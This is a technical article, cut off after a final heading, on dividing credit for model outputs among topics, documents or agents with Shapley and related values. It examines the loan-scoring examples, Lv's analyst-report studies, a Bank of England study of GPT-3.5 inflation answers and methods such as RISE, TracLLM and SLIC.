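So far every sentence has belonged to one topic, but "My car payments take up 4% of my salary" is about both income and debts. Suppose such a sentence adds 2 points whenever it is in the application, while the rest of the income text adds 4 and the rest of the debts text subtracts 3. The analyst has at least five ways to handle it:

| Rule for the shared sentence | Income | Debts | Fall in score when income is removed |
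|---|---|---|---|
| Assign it to income | 6 | −3 | 6 |
| Assign it to debts | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Keep it only if both topics are present | 5 | −2 | 6 |
| Keep it if either topic is present | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Make it a third topic, worth 2 | 4 | −3 | 4 |

The third and fourth rules give identical Shapley values, although removing income has different effects under them. An analyst who lets a sentence have two labels must therefore state when the sentence stays in the text. A separate topic for shared sentences is the clearest solution here because it shows how many points are in dispute, but it becomes unwieldy with many topics, since ten topics have 45 possible pairs.

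Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning each feature to one topic in each analysis, even if its weights for two topics are nearly equal. A slightly different factorisation could then move the feature's whole value from one topic to another.

If a program assigns the labels, its mistakes also affect the attribution, and random ones make topics look more alike than they are. Suppose income is worth 6 points and debts −3, and the program puts 10% of each topic's effect under the other label. If the effects add up, income gets 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 3 = 5.1 and debts get −2.1.

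A single labelling error can distort the attribution more when the text repeats information. Suppose two sentences state the applicant's income and either one is enough for 6 points. If the program labels both correctly, income gets all 6. If it labels one of them "debts", that sentence stays in the text when the analyst removes income, and each topic gets 3 points for the same information. This could happen even if the program's overall accuracy is excellent, so after removing a topic, the analyst should check the remaining text for mentions of it.

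### Nested topics and the Owen value

An analyst may want separate values for salary and bonuses without that split changing the value of savings. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, allows this. It averages marginal contributions as the Shapley value does, but only over orders that keep the members of each group together.

In the loan table, if income and employment form a group, debts can come before both or after both but never between them. That leaves four of the six orders. Income gets (0.20 + 0.06 + 0.23 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.135, employment gets 0.110 and debts get −0.145. Income and employment add up to 0.245, the same value they got as a merged topic.

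This always happens because the Owen value first divides the credit among whole groups and then divides each group's share among its members. In the first step, it uses the ordinary Shapley value with groups as players. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) states that, for a given grouping, this is the only division among groups that satisfies a version of the Shapley axioms.

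If the analyst splits income into four topics but keeps them in one group, the group still gets its 6 points and savings still gets 2. The Owen value also divides the extra 2 points for covering both subjects equally between income and savings, however finely she splits income. It takes less computation too. For twenty topics in four groups of five, it requires evaluating at most 1,024 coalitions instead of more than a million.

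The Owen value protects the attribution from splits within a group, but the analyst still has to choose the groups, and that choice can double a topic's credit. With three fully redundant topics, if she groups income with employment, each gets 1.5 and the employer's letter gets 3. If she groups the letter with employment instead, income gets 3.

### Grouping similar documents

An analyst with many documents may group them simply to save computation. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) is about how to fairly pay people whose documents a language model summarises, but its method, Cluster Shapley, also gives unusually direct evidence of how grouping affects Shapley values.

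The method first embeds each document and forms clusters in which no two documents are further apart than a limit, ε. The distance between two documents is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The method then calculates Shapley values with the clusters as players and divides each cluster's value equally among its documents.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested this on Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two questions per product and the eight most relevant reviews for each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a summary from each of the 255 non-empty subsets of the eight reviews, then scored each summary from 0 to 10 for how well it covered the information. Ye and Yoganarasimhan averaged four ratings per summary. The exact calculation cost about $1.30 per question.

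For a question about the quality of a wireless controller, reviews 1 and 6 both said that it was cheap and good without giving details. Their exact values were 0.59 and 0.53, and Cluster Shapley put them in the same cluster and gave each 0.58. It needed six clusters for this question, and so 63 subsets instead of 255. Across all 48 questions, the average exact value was 1.084 and the errors were:

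| Distance limit ε | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error | Cost relative to exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.231 | 26.5% | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.191 | 21.1% | 0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.197 | 21.4% | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.091 | 11.9% | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 7.5% | 0.77 |

With a small budget, Cluster Shapley's average error was around 0.2, while methods that sample orders or subsets at random had errors above 0.4. This advantage disappeared above about 150 subsets. Dividing credit in proportion to each review's relevance to the question gave a percentage error of 32%, and dividing it equally gave 158%. But the two rules had almost the same mean absolute error (0.337 and 0.328), so the gap between the percentages probably reflects large relative errors on reviews with very small values.

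Smaller clusters didn't always improve accuracy. The mean absolute error rose slightly when ε fell from 0.50 to 0.40, and the mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, was higher at 0.30 than at 0.60. Ye and Yoganarasimhan attribute the irregular pattern to randomness in the language model's ratings, but it could also occur without any randomness. For example, if four fully redundant reviews are together worth 6, a single cluster gives each review its correct value of 1.5. If a smaller ε leaves one review outside, the two clusters get 3 each, so that review gets 3 and the others get 1 each. A review's payment can therefore double because its wording is just different enough to fall outside the cluster.

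Ye and Yoganarasimhan's theory allows for this kind of error. Even when the cluster values are exact, documents in the same cluster may deserve different values, and the cluster's value may differ from the sum of its members' exact values. They limit the first source of error by assuming that similar documents make similar marginal contributions. In their data, for documents no more than 0.4 apart, the difference in marginal contributions was at most 2.5 times the distance in over 95% of cases. At ε = 0.20, that would allow a difference of 0.5, far larger than the average error they observed.

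In one appendix proof, though, they argue that a cluster's value must equal the sum of its members' values because those sums satisfy the Shapley axioms at the cluster level. The three redundant topics are a counterexample. After the merger, "work" and the employer's letter make the same marginal contributions, so the symmetry axiom requires them to have equal values, but the sums are 4 for "work" and 2 for the letter.

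They also describe a variant that avoids the second source of error. It chooses one representative document per cluster, estimates that document's value among all the original documents, and gives the same value to the rest of the cluster. In the example with four redundant reviews, this gives every review a value of 1.5 wherever the boundary falls.

Documents come as separate items with authors, so exact values for single documents are a reasonable standard for judging the clusters. Topics don't provide a similar standard. Lv's study of analysts' reports, for example, used 17 topics but could reasonably have used 10 or 30.

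### Reporting how much the list matters

Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for grouping features, and that it may be useful to explain the same prediction with several groupings. An analyst can often do this without running the model again, because any list made by merging topics uses coalitions she has already scored. Splitting a topic requires new runs.

She should also test what happens when a topic is missing from the list. Its text might be absent throughout, or it might stay in every input as background. The eight scores in the loan table are enough to calculate all these versions:

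| Topic list | Income | Employment | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate topics | 0.132 | 0.107 | −0.138 |
| Income and employment merged | 0.245 together | | −0.145 |
| Employment and debts merged | 0.125 | −0.025 together | |
| Income and debts merged | 0.000 together | 0.100 | |
| Employment unlisted, text always absent | 0.215 | | −0.135 |
| Employment unlisted, text always present | 0.055 | | −0.135 |

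When employment is left off the list, income's value is either 0.215 or 0.055, depending on whether the employment text stays in the input. If that text was removed, adding employment to the list lowers income's value by 0.083. Adding income to a list of employment and debts lowers employment's value by the same amount. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) defines this equality as *balanced contributions*, and the Shapley value always satisfies it.

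The fourth row shows that a broad topic can hide large effects. Income and debts have large and opposite effects, but an analyst who merged them under "finances" would report a contribution of zero.

An analyst making such a comparison should choose the alternative lists before seeing their results, and publish the lists with the rules for labelling shared sentences. She should compare a merged topic with the sum of its parts, not with its largest part. She can then report a range for each topic and say which rankings hold across the lists. For this applicant, debts lowered the score by 0.135 to 0.145 in the lists where they were a separate topic, while income contributed between 0.055 and 0.215 in the lists where it was.

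## What have published topic decompositions found?

Three of the most detailed topic decompositions are Lv's two studies of stock analysts' reports and a study by three Bank of England economists of a language model's answers to an inflation survey. Lv uses Shapley values to divide a regression's success in predicting stock returns among topics. The Bank of England study uses them to divide an answer the language model gave, so it is the only one of the three that bears on what a language model's output depends on.

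### Stock returns around the publication of a report

Lv collected 122,252 reports from 2000 to 2023 on companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US firms. Lv gave ChatGPT a sample of 100 reports and asked for mutually exclusive topics that would cover every sentence. Subdividing some of these and adding a category for leftovers gave 17 topics, including income statement analysis, risk factors, valuation, and investment thesis (the main reasons to buy or avoid the stock). GPT-4 Turbo then assigned 17,028 sentences to these topics. Lv trained BERT on the results and used it to sort all seven million sentences in the collection.

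BERT's topic matched the label for 89% of the sentences in a test sample. If GPT-4 Turbo supplied those labels too, the figure measures agreement with another language model rather than with a human reader. In a later paper, Lv describes what seem to be the same 17,028 sentences as labeled by hand, so the source of the labels is unclear.

Next, LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight language model from Meta, computed an embedding of 5,120 numbers for each token. A report's embedding is the average over its N tokens, so it splits exactly into one part per topic:

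report embedding = Σ (sum of the embeddings of topic p's tokens) / N

where the outer sum runs over the 17 topics. Lv used these embeddings in a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients to limit overfitting. The regression predicts how far the stock's return differed from the market's over three days, from the day before the report to the day after. Lv trained a new regression each year on earlier reports and tested it on that year's reports, from 2015 to 2023. The value function is the regression's R² on the test reports:

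v(S) = 1 − Σ (actual return − predicted return)² / Σ (actual return)²

R² is 0 for a regression that always predicts zero and can be negative for a bad one. With whole reports, R² was 10.19%. It depended a good deal on the language model, reaching only 5.72% with embeddings from BERT and 5.57% with a small embedding model from OpenAI.

### How surrounding text contaminates an embedding

The sum over topics is exact, but LLaMA processes the whole report at once, so one topic's part can reflect the text of another, as in the loan example. If an analyst writes "We therefore raise our target price" after two paragraphs on strong sales, the embedding of that sentence contains information about the sales. Removing the income statement part of the report's embedding leaves this information behind, and the method attributes it to valuation. In LLaMA, each token draws only on the text before it, so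 topics that usually appear late in a report should pick up the most information from other topics.

To keep sentences from affecting each other's embeddings, Lv ran each one through the language model separately and averaged the embeddings, weighted by sentence length. A single sentence about both sales and valuation still mixes the two topics. R² fell from 10.19% with full reports to 7.94%. Lv interprets the lost 2.25 points as information from context, which seems reasonable, since a sentence such as "This was well below our estimate" means little by itself. More than a fifth of what the full reports explain therefore belongs to no topic, and the Shapley values divide only the remaining 7.94 points.

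Income statement analysis gets 67% of that remainder, or about 5.3 points, although it makes up only 17% of the sentences. Those points are 52% of the full reports' 10.19. Investment thesis gets 1.76 points and valuation 1.51. Together, these three topics get about 8.6 points, or 108% of the remainder, so the percentages are not shares in the ordinary sense. The other 14 topics must add up to about −0.65 points. A topic has a negative value when adding it makes the predictions worse on average.

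Among the income statement sentences, Lv found that those interpreting the figures contributed nearly three times as much as those only reporting them. Sentences about past results contributed about three times as much as sentences about expected results.

### One regression or 131,072?

Lv removes a topic by setting its part of the embedding to zero. The meaning of the 67% depends on whether Lv trains a new regression for each coalition or uses one regression, trained on all the topics, to produce every score, which Lv doesn't state outright.

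Suppose there is a single regression, and ignore its constant term. Its prediction F for a report is then a sum of 17 parts, one per topic, and leaving out a topic removes its part. Write f_p for topic p's part and r for the actual return. Expanding the square in v(S) produces products of two topics' parts but never of three. Every joint effect therefore involves just two topics, and the Shapley value splits it in half. The result is a short formula:

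φ_p = Σ f_p × (2r − F) / Σ r²

where the sums run over the test reports. If the regression gives a topic no weight, f_p is always zero and so is the topic's Shapley value. The 67% would then describe what this particular regression uses, and Lv could have calculated it without going through any coalitions.

If each coalition gets its own regression, the 67% measures what the text can predict. A topic can then get credit for information it shares with a more useful topic, as the employment section did in the earlier example of explained variance. Seventeen topics form 131,072 coalitions, so nine test years would require nearly 1.2 million regressions.

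Retraining seems more likely, though neither paper confirms it. Lv describes the zeros in a footnote as inputs "for model estimation", and trained separate regressions when comparing other sets of inputs. The later paper refers to "yearly fitted Ridge models", which is consistent with either procedure.

One of those other comparisons shows how large the overlap between inputs can be. A regression on changes in the analysts' own numbers (their recommendations, earnings forecasts and target prices) had an R² of 9.01%. The text alone reached 10.19%, and the two together reached 12.28%. The text therefore adds 10.19 percentage points if it comes first and 3.27 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6.73 and that of the numbers is 5.55. More than half of the variance explained by either source is also explained by the other. Topics within a report probably overlap in a similar way, because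 an analyst who describes strong sales often also raises the target price.

R² was 9.80% for reports published in the first week after an earnings announcement, 0.60% in the second week and −8.71% in the third, so many of the informative reports discuss news that has only just moved the price. Lv tested whether analysts merely repeat what managers say on earnings calls, and found that the reports add information beyond the call transcripts. The decomposition is good evidence that income statement text is associated with price changes around the time of publication. It doesn't show that the text caused those changes, or that LLaMA would attend to income statements if asked about a stock.

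### Returns over the following year

In *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025), Lv found that the ranking of topics changes completely when the outcome is the stock's return over the next 12 months. The study uses 1.2 million reports on a wider range of US companies and embeddings from LLaMA-3-8B. Each month, a hypothetical investor ranks stocks by the regression's average prediction from the past year's reports, buys the top tenth and bets against the bottom tenth. The value function is the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, so a high ratio means a good return for the risk.

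Lv combined the 17 topics into five categories. Strategic outlook consists of investment thesis and valuation, while financial analysis includes the income statement.

| Category | Share of sentences | Shapley value | Share of credit | Sharpe ratio when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outlook | 15% | 0.24 | 41% | 0.93 |
| Company and industry overview | 29% | 0.16 | 28% | 0.38 |
| Financial analysis | 37% | 0.09 | 16% | 0.41 |
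| Risk and governance | 14% | 0.06 | 11% | 0.37 |
| Additional content | 6% | 0.02 | 3% | Not given |

Lv calls the low value for financial analysis surprising, given the earlier result, and suggests that markets absorb financial data too quickly for it to predict returns over a year. The two studies also differ in their companies, language model and categories, so other explanations are possible. Lv's explanation is still plausible, and it shows how a topic's value can fall from largest to third because the outcome has changed, even if the language model processes the text in the same way.

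A topic's share of the credit can also change when only the performance measure changes. If the value function is the portfolio's average return instead of its Sharpe ratio, the risk and governance topic gets 21% of the credit instead of 11%, and strategic outlook gets 31% instead of 41%.

### When a part outperforms the whole

A portfolio that uses only the strategic outlook text has a Sharpe ratio of 0.93. Portfolios that use whole reports have ratios between 0.62 and 0.69, depending on how many months of reports the investor averages. The five Shapley values add up to about 0.57. The sum may be lower than the whole-report ratios because it is based on sentence-by-sentence embeddings, although Lv describes the loss from using them as minimal.

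Strategic outlook's 41% share is hard to interpret. Used alone, the category achieves a Sharpe ratio about 135% of the best result for whole reports. The other four categories all have positive Shapley values and together receive 59% of the credit, yet adding them to strategic outlook lowers the Sharpe ratio by at least 0.24. An investor who kept every category with a positive value would therefore do worse than one who kept only strategic outlook.

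The apparent contradiction arises because strategic outlook leads the table, at 0.24, by scoring so well alone. If the five categories are the players and an empty report scores zero, strategic outlook comes first in a fifth of the possible orders and adds 0.93 each time, which accounts for 0.19 of its Shapley value. In the other orders it adds only about 0.07 on average, whereas company and industry overview adds about 0.11 on average when at least one other category is already present.

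This calculation is rough. In a separate analysis, Lv split the strategic outlook text into smaller topics, whose Shapley values add up to about 0.78 instead of 0.93. If strategic outlook alone scores 0.78, it adds about 0.11 on average to other categories, the same as company and industry overview. Lv also describes adding up the topics' values within each category, but this sum can differ from the Shapley value of the category treated as a single player.

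One topic can probably predict returns better than the whole report because of how Lv combines topics. In most regressions, a new topic would add new variables, which could get zero weight if they were useless. Lv instead adds the new topic's embedding into the same 4,096 numbers. As a simplified example, suppose one of those numbers measures optimism, and only optimism in the strategic outlook predicts returns. If the whole report's number is 15% strategic optimism and 85% irrelevant optimism, and the two vary equally and independently, only about 3% of the variation in the combined number comes from the useful part. The real loss must be much smaller, because different topics affect different numbers in the embedding, so the regression can partly separate them.

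Lv's earlier study contains a milder example. Deleting all the numerals from the reports raised the regression's R² from 10.19% to 10.95%.

Chance may also explain some of the gap between the Sharpe ratios of 0.93 and 0.69. Over the portfolios' 234 months, a Sharpe ratio of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.23, so the gap could easily be noise unless the two portfolios' returns moved closely together. Strategic outlook is also the best of the four categories that Lv tested alone, and the best of several results tends to be partly due to luck.

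Some further evidence comes from a test Lv ran for a different reason. A language model's training data might have included later news about a company, so Lv repeated the exercise using only the months after each model's training data ended.

| Language model | Whole reports | Strategic outlook alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 1.32 |
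| LLaMA-3-8B | 1.28 | 2.37 |

Strategic outlook had the higher Sharpe ratio with three of the four models. This is weak support because the periods for the models overlap, and the one for LLaMA-3 lasts only 15 months.

Lv regards the strong result for strategic outlook alone as validating the Shapley values, but a topic's score when used alone is one of the inputs to its Shapley value, so the two would tend to agree anyway. Both rank strategic outlook first. Second place goes to company and industry overview by Shapley value and to financial analysis in the single-topic portfolios. For an investor deciding what to read, the scores for the individual coalitions would be more useful than either ranking, since they show directly which combination of topics did best.

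The labelling rules can also affect the results. Within strategic outlook, Lv found that statements about a company's fundamentals, such as its growth strategy, received 87% of the credit and statements about risk received 13%. But the labelling prompt counted any sentence with both a short-term risk and a fundamental factor as fundamental, so some of the 87% may belong to sentences about risk.

### A language model's answer about inflation

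In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Bank of England economists had GPT-3.5 answer the Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey as each of about 3,800 people who took part in February 2023. Each prompt contains a person's age, income, housing and other details, recent price rises in several categories, and a question about how prices in general have changed over the past 12 months. GPT-3.5 chose from a list of ranges, and the economists converted each choice to its midpoint, or to 15.5% for "more than 15%". They used the least random setting for the decomposition.

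GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in UK inflation, so it had to rely on the prompt for news of the surge. The prompt gave these figures:

| Category | Price rise in the prompt | Average, 1989 to 2021 | Weight in the official index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 17% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| Restaurants and cafés | 9.8% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Energy | 88% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Everything else | 5.0% | 1.7% | 78.9% |

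The economists treat food and restaurants as one topic, which leaves three. They justify this by the linearity of the Shapley formula, which doesn't guarantee that merging is harmless. Write F, E and O for the price rises in the prompt for food and restaurants, energy, and everything else. Write F₀, E₀ and O₀ for their reference values, and g for the model's average answer. The Shapley value for energy has four terms:

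φ_E = ⅓ [g(F₀, E, O₀) − g(F₀, E₀, O₀)]
  + ⅙ [g(F, E, O₀) − g(F, E₀, O₀)]
  + ⅙ [g(F₀, E, O) − g(F₀, E₀, O)]
  + ⅓ [g(F, E, O) − g(F, E₀, O)]

Each bracket is the change in the answer when energy goes from its reference value to 88%, weighted by its share of the six possible orders, as in the loan table.

The economists compare the Shapley values with a simpler one-at-a-time method, which uses only the first bracket. With all the price rises in the prompt, the model's average answer was 11.80%. The paper gives these contributions, in percentage points:

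| Method | Food and restaurants | Energy | Everything else | Total as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 7.04 | 1.74 | 2.10 | 11.87 |
| Shapley value | 6.18 | 2.79 | 1.76 | 11.73 |

The economists note that neither total equals 11.80 and suggest that the model's answers are slightly inconsistent. Inconsistency can't explain the Shapley total, because Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and empty coalitions. The average answer with every price rise set to zero was 0.07%, and 11.80 − 0.07 is exactly 11.73, the Shapley total.

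More seriously, the three contributions in each row don't add up to the printed total. The Shapley values add up to 10.73 and the one-at-a-time effects to 10.88, both about a point short. The same column probably contains an error in both rows, but it isn't clear which column. The economists say the topics rank the same under both methods, which would be true if the printed energy figures were a point too low. But they also report that energy's contribution is more than 50% higher under the Shapley value, which fits the printed figures but not the corrected ones. Food and restaurants come first by a wide margin in any case, but the order of the other two topics is uncertain.

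The methods also seem to use different reference values. The economists present the formula with historical averages as the reference values, but set absent topics to zero when calculating the Shapley values. In the one-at-a-time runs, the topic under test starts from zero while the others apparently stay at their averages. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore come from the reference values, although the economists attribute it to interactions between topics.

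The results include direct evidence of an interaction. With food, restaurants and energy at their February 2023 values and everything else at zero, the effect on the answer was 11.09 points. That is more than the sum of the one-at-a-time effects of food and energy, even if one of those effects is a point too low in the table.

The same test also shows that the model weights the news poorly. With the official weights, these price rises would produce overall inflation of about 6%, not 11%. Raising everything else from zero to 5% should then add 3.9 points, because that category makes up nearly four fifths of the index, but it added only about 0.7. The difference between the answers to two prompts is easier to interpret here than a Shapley value, which would average this effect with three others.

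### Energy at 88% and no other price rises

In the first and third brackets of the formula, which carry half the total weight, energy prices rise by 88% while food prices stay at their reference level. With historical averages as the reference, the prompt would describe an economy in which energy prices have nearly doubled and food prices have risen by 2.4%. With zeros as the reference, as in the economists' calculation, food prices don't rise at all, and in the first bracket nothing rises except energy prices. A real economy is very unlikely to look like this, because farms, food factories and restaurants all use energy.

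Such prompts also have the advantage of stating a value for every price rise, so the model doesn't have to infer missing values, and energy can't get credit merely for its correlation with food prices.

The drawback is that the model may respond erratically to such unusual inputs, and there are signs that it did. The economists varied each price rise separately and measured how the answer changed. Over the range where the model responds steadily, each extra point of energy inflation adds 0.15 points to the answer. At that rate, energy inflation of 88% would add about 13 points, but the one-at-a-time effect was only 1.74. The response to food prices doesn't rise consistently at very high values. For everything else, the answer hardly changes between 0% and 2% and then climbs steadily. The economists conclude that the model has no consistent representation of how inflation works.

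The survey's answer options may have contributed to these odd patterns. No answer can count as more than 15.5%, so once the model's answer for a person is in the top range, further bad news can't raise it.

The complete prompt is also far outside the model's training data, since UK energy inflation had never been close to 88% in the decades before that data ended, so using more plausible coalitions would not solve the whole problem. A decomposition of an ordinary month's prices might better show how the model usually answers.

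With the language model, the economists could change one price and hold the others fixed, so correlation between prices in the real economy didn't limit them. They couldn't do this with human respondents, so they compared past survey averages with past price rises, and the prices of different goods tend to rise together. The estimated effect of food prices on people was stable, at 0.30 to 0.32 points per point of food inflation, but the effect of everything else ranged from 0.11 to 0.67, depending on which years they included. Food prices influence both people and the model more than their weight in the index justifies, although the model reacts about twice as strongly as people do.

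### Newer models

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the economists warn that their results may not apply to other models. They asked later OpenAI models the same survey question without any price news. The average answer rose by about three percentage points for each later year of release, even among models with the same official training cutoff. The economists suspect that later training with user feedback exposed the models to talk of high inflation. If so, a decomposition that treats missing news as the reference would start from a different answer in each model and could give the same price rise a different contribution.

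There is less evidence on current models. Chen and Guo divided risk scores from ChatGPT-5.2 among topics, but the text they treated as absent stayed in the prompt, unlike in the inflation study.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids coalitions by building the decomposition into the model. The logit of a token, which is its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities, is a sum over concepts in the model's internal representation:

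logit of token y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is a residual that belongs to no concept. A large residual would mean that the listed topics explain little of the output. Shapley values have no such term because the efficiency axiom requires the contributions to add up to the total being divided. Lv's 2.25 points for context play a similar role, but only because Lv measured them separately.

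These contributions still don't identify which part of a prompt was responsible. A concept such as "income" could become active because of a stated salary or a job title. To trace an output to the input, the same paper replaces input tokens with a baseline that the model was trained to treat as absent. This should reduce the problem of strange inputs, because the baseline appeared in training. But the method scores each token by the effect of replacing that token, so it may assign very low scores to a fact that the prompt states twice.

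## What happens when a language model is given the same information more than once?

Long documents often state a fact in several places. A loan application might give the applicant's income in a form, in a covering letter and again beside the car payments. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in long documents with charts and tables. For 19.5% of 154 benchmark questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the places the benchmark lists as evidence. For questions about financial reports, the share was over half (14 of 26, in a slightly larger sample). A language model searched for the copies, and two people who checked some of its work found that it had missed a few, so the true rates are probably higher.

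Yuan and colleagues then counted how many of a model's correct answers stayed correct after they hid first the listed evidence, then every copy they had found. For comparison, they also hid facts that a document states only once.

| Model | Listed evidence hidden | Every known copy hidden | Fact stated only once, then hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
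| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Hiding the listed evidence left most answers unchanged, so a leave-one-out test would usually have rated it unimportant. But 41% to 56% of the answers held when only the listed evidence was hidden and failed when every known copy was hidden. All four models also did better with every known copy of a fact hidden than when a fact had only one location and that was hidden. Missed copies would explain this pattern, though each model had only 25 to 32 questions with copies.

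### Does repetition inflate credit?

Sengupta and colleagues, who gave the café example, worry about the opposite error. They imagine a prompt that states a safety instruction five times and a model that behaves as it would after one statement. They warn that methods based on marginal effects may still give the instruction about five times as much importance as if it were stated once.

Whether this happens depends on how a method combines the marginal contributions. Suppose an instruction is worth 6 points, any one copy is enough, and nothing else in the prompt affects its contribution:

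| Rule | Single copy | Each of five copies | Five copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the largest 20% of marginal contributions | 6 | 6 | 30 |

Suppose a prompt contains five copies of a passage, and any one of them is enough to raise the output's score by 6 points. Leave-one-out gives each copy zero, because removing one leaves the other four. The Shapley value averages what each copy adds over every order in which the passages could be added, so each gets 1.2 points and the total is still 6. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding the passages in a long prompt that led to an output, averages only each passage's largest contributions. The paper argues that an ordinary average can dilute a passage's score. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" helps a model conclude that Alice is taller than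 Charlie only if the prompt also compares Bob with Charlie, so the ordinary average includes orders in which the passage didn't help. Each of the five copies comes first in a fifth of the orders, so averaging the largest fifth of its contributions gives it the full 6 points. This is useful for finding all five copies, but their scores now add up to 30 instead of 6.

Repeating a topic, like splitting one, can shift Shapley credit between it and the rest of the prompt. Suppose an employer's letter could replace the income statement. Stating the income five times then raises the combined credit of those statements from 3 points to 5. If the model instead needs both an instruction and a question, stating the instruction five times lowers the instruction's combined credit from 3 points to 1, because when the parts of the prompt are added in random order, the question usually comes after at least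 one copy of the instruction and gets the credit for completing the pair.

Repetition may also change what the model does. A model might follow an instruction more reliably after reading it five times, and then it would be correct to give the instruction some extra credit. Sengupta and colleagues try to rule this out by comparing only prompts that lead to the same answer or the same most likely next token. But the probability of that answer or token can still change, and their perturbation scores measure such changes.

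### A score for information found nowhere else

Their remedy, RISE, scores each part of a prompt by the information it adds to all the others:

score of part i = I(Cᵢ; T | rest) / Σ I(Cⱼ; T | rest)

Here I(Cᵢ; T | rest) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much part i reduces uncertainty about the output T for someone who already knows the rest of the prompt. The denominator sums this quantity over all parts, so the scores normally add up to 1.

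As the café example showed, two exact copies both score zero, so adding a copy of an instruction reduces the original's score from positive to zero. Sengupta and colleagues state that adding a redundant part leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged, which can't hold in general because a copy is redundant. For the same reason, RISE doesn't meet their requirement that importance stay the same however often a prompt repeats something.

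Dividing each score by the total can make this worse. If a prompt includes the income twice and ends with a polite remark that barely affects the answer, the remark may be the only part with a nonzero score, and it would then get all the credit.

Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE on prompts from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They split each prompt into instructions, passages and a question, then duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts. The first comparison used 20 examples:

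| Method | Stability of the ranking (higher is better) | Overlap of the top five parts (higher is better) | Splitting between duplicates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Attention scores measure how strongly the model's attention mechanism weights each part of the input, while perturbation scores measure the effect of removing that part. RISE had the least stable rankings, which Sengupta and colleagues say is expected of a method that moves credit away from duplicates. RISE's main purpose is to reduce the splitting of credit between duplicates, but attention split credit less than RISE did.

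A further test used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 30 prompts with overlapping passages. It scored each method by how much more the answer's log probability fell after removing the two parts the method ranked highest than after removing the two it ranked lowest. RISE did no better than leave-one-out in this test. Both scored 3.79, with a standard deviation of 5.48, and they matched to four decimal places on how far they split credit between overlapping passages. Attention scored −3.15.

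A separate breakdown by type of change gives RISE splitting scores of 0.06 to 0.10 and ranking stability of about 0.7, which are hard to reconcile with the other figures of 0.50 and 0.31. In an example prompt, a light version of RISE gave the question almost no credit, while perturbation gave it 92%. Sengupta and colleagues consider this a strength of RISE because removing the question disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence. But a model can seldom work out the question from the passages alone, so a score for information found nowhere else should give the question plenty of credit.

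### Cloned agents

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) studies the same problem with agents instead of topics. An agent here is a language model that handles part of a shared task. Three agents worked separately on medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark, and another model scored their combined answers against a list of weighted criteria. Jiang and colleagues scored every combination of agents to get exact Shapley values for 50 cases, then checked how well methods that need less computation reproduced them.

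The paper's method, SLIC, uses a transcript of one run to infer which agents' statements would have been enough to meet each criterion. If either agent A or agent B would have been enough, it records "A or B" and divides the points by the Shapley formula. The comparison also includes a language model that assigns credit directly. In the table, rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The error is the sum of the differences from the exact values, in points.

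| Method | Rank agreement | Error | Rank agreement with clones | Error with clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 0.000 | 21.18 |
| Direct judgement by a language model | 0.479 | 12.90 | 0.479 | 12.90 |
| SLIC | 0.814 | 6.61 | 0.814 | 6.61 |

For the last two columns, Jiang and colleagues assume that every agent has an identical clone, and add up the credit for each pair. Removing any one agent then changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives every agent zero credit, while the Shapley value credits both members of a pair equally. In a four-agent version of the experiment, cloning raised leave-one-out's error from 14.4 to 17.0.

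The figures for clones seem to have been calculated rather than measured in new runs. If leave-one-out assigns every agent zero, its error is the total size of the exact values. The table also still lists four runs for leave-one-out, which is the number needed for three agents, while six agents would need seven. The leave-one-out result still holds because it follows from the definition, but the identical figures for SLIC are not evidence that it can handle clones.

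One of SLIC's errors is a reason for doubt. In a case worth 7 points, agents A and B both identified leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, as the likely cause of a patient's ulcers. Either answer met the criterion, so each agent should have received 3.5 points, but SLIC accepted only A's wording and gave A all 7. Jiang and colleagues list such missed alternatives among SLIC's recurring failures.

The framework usefully distinguishes independent copies from restatements. If agent C only rewrites evidence from agent B, removing B also removes C's version. If a later agent could have used B's evidence directly, C adds nothing to any combination of agents and gets zero credit. Two sentences in a prompt that give the same information are more like independent copies, because deleting one leaves the other in place.

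### Duplicates, complements and chains

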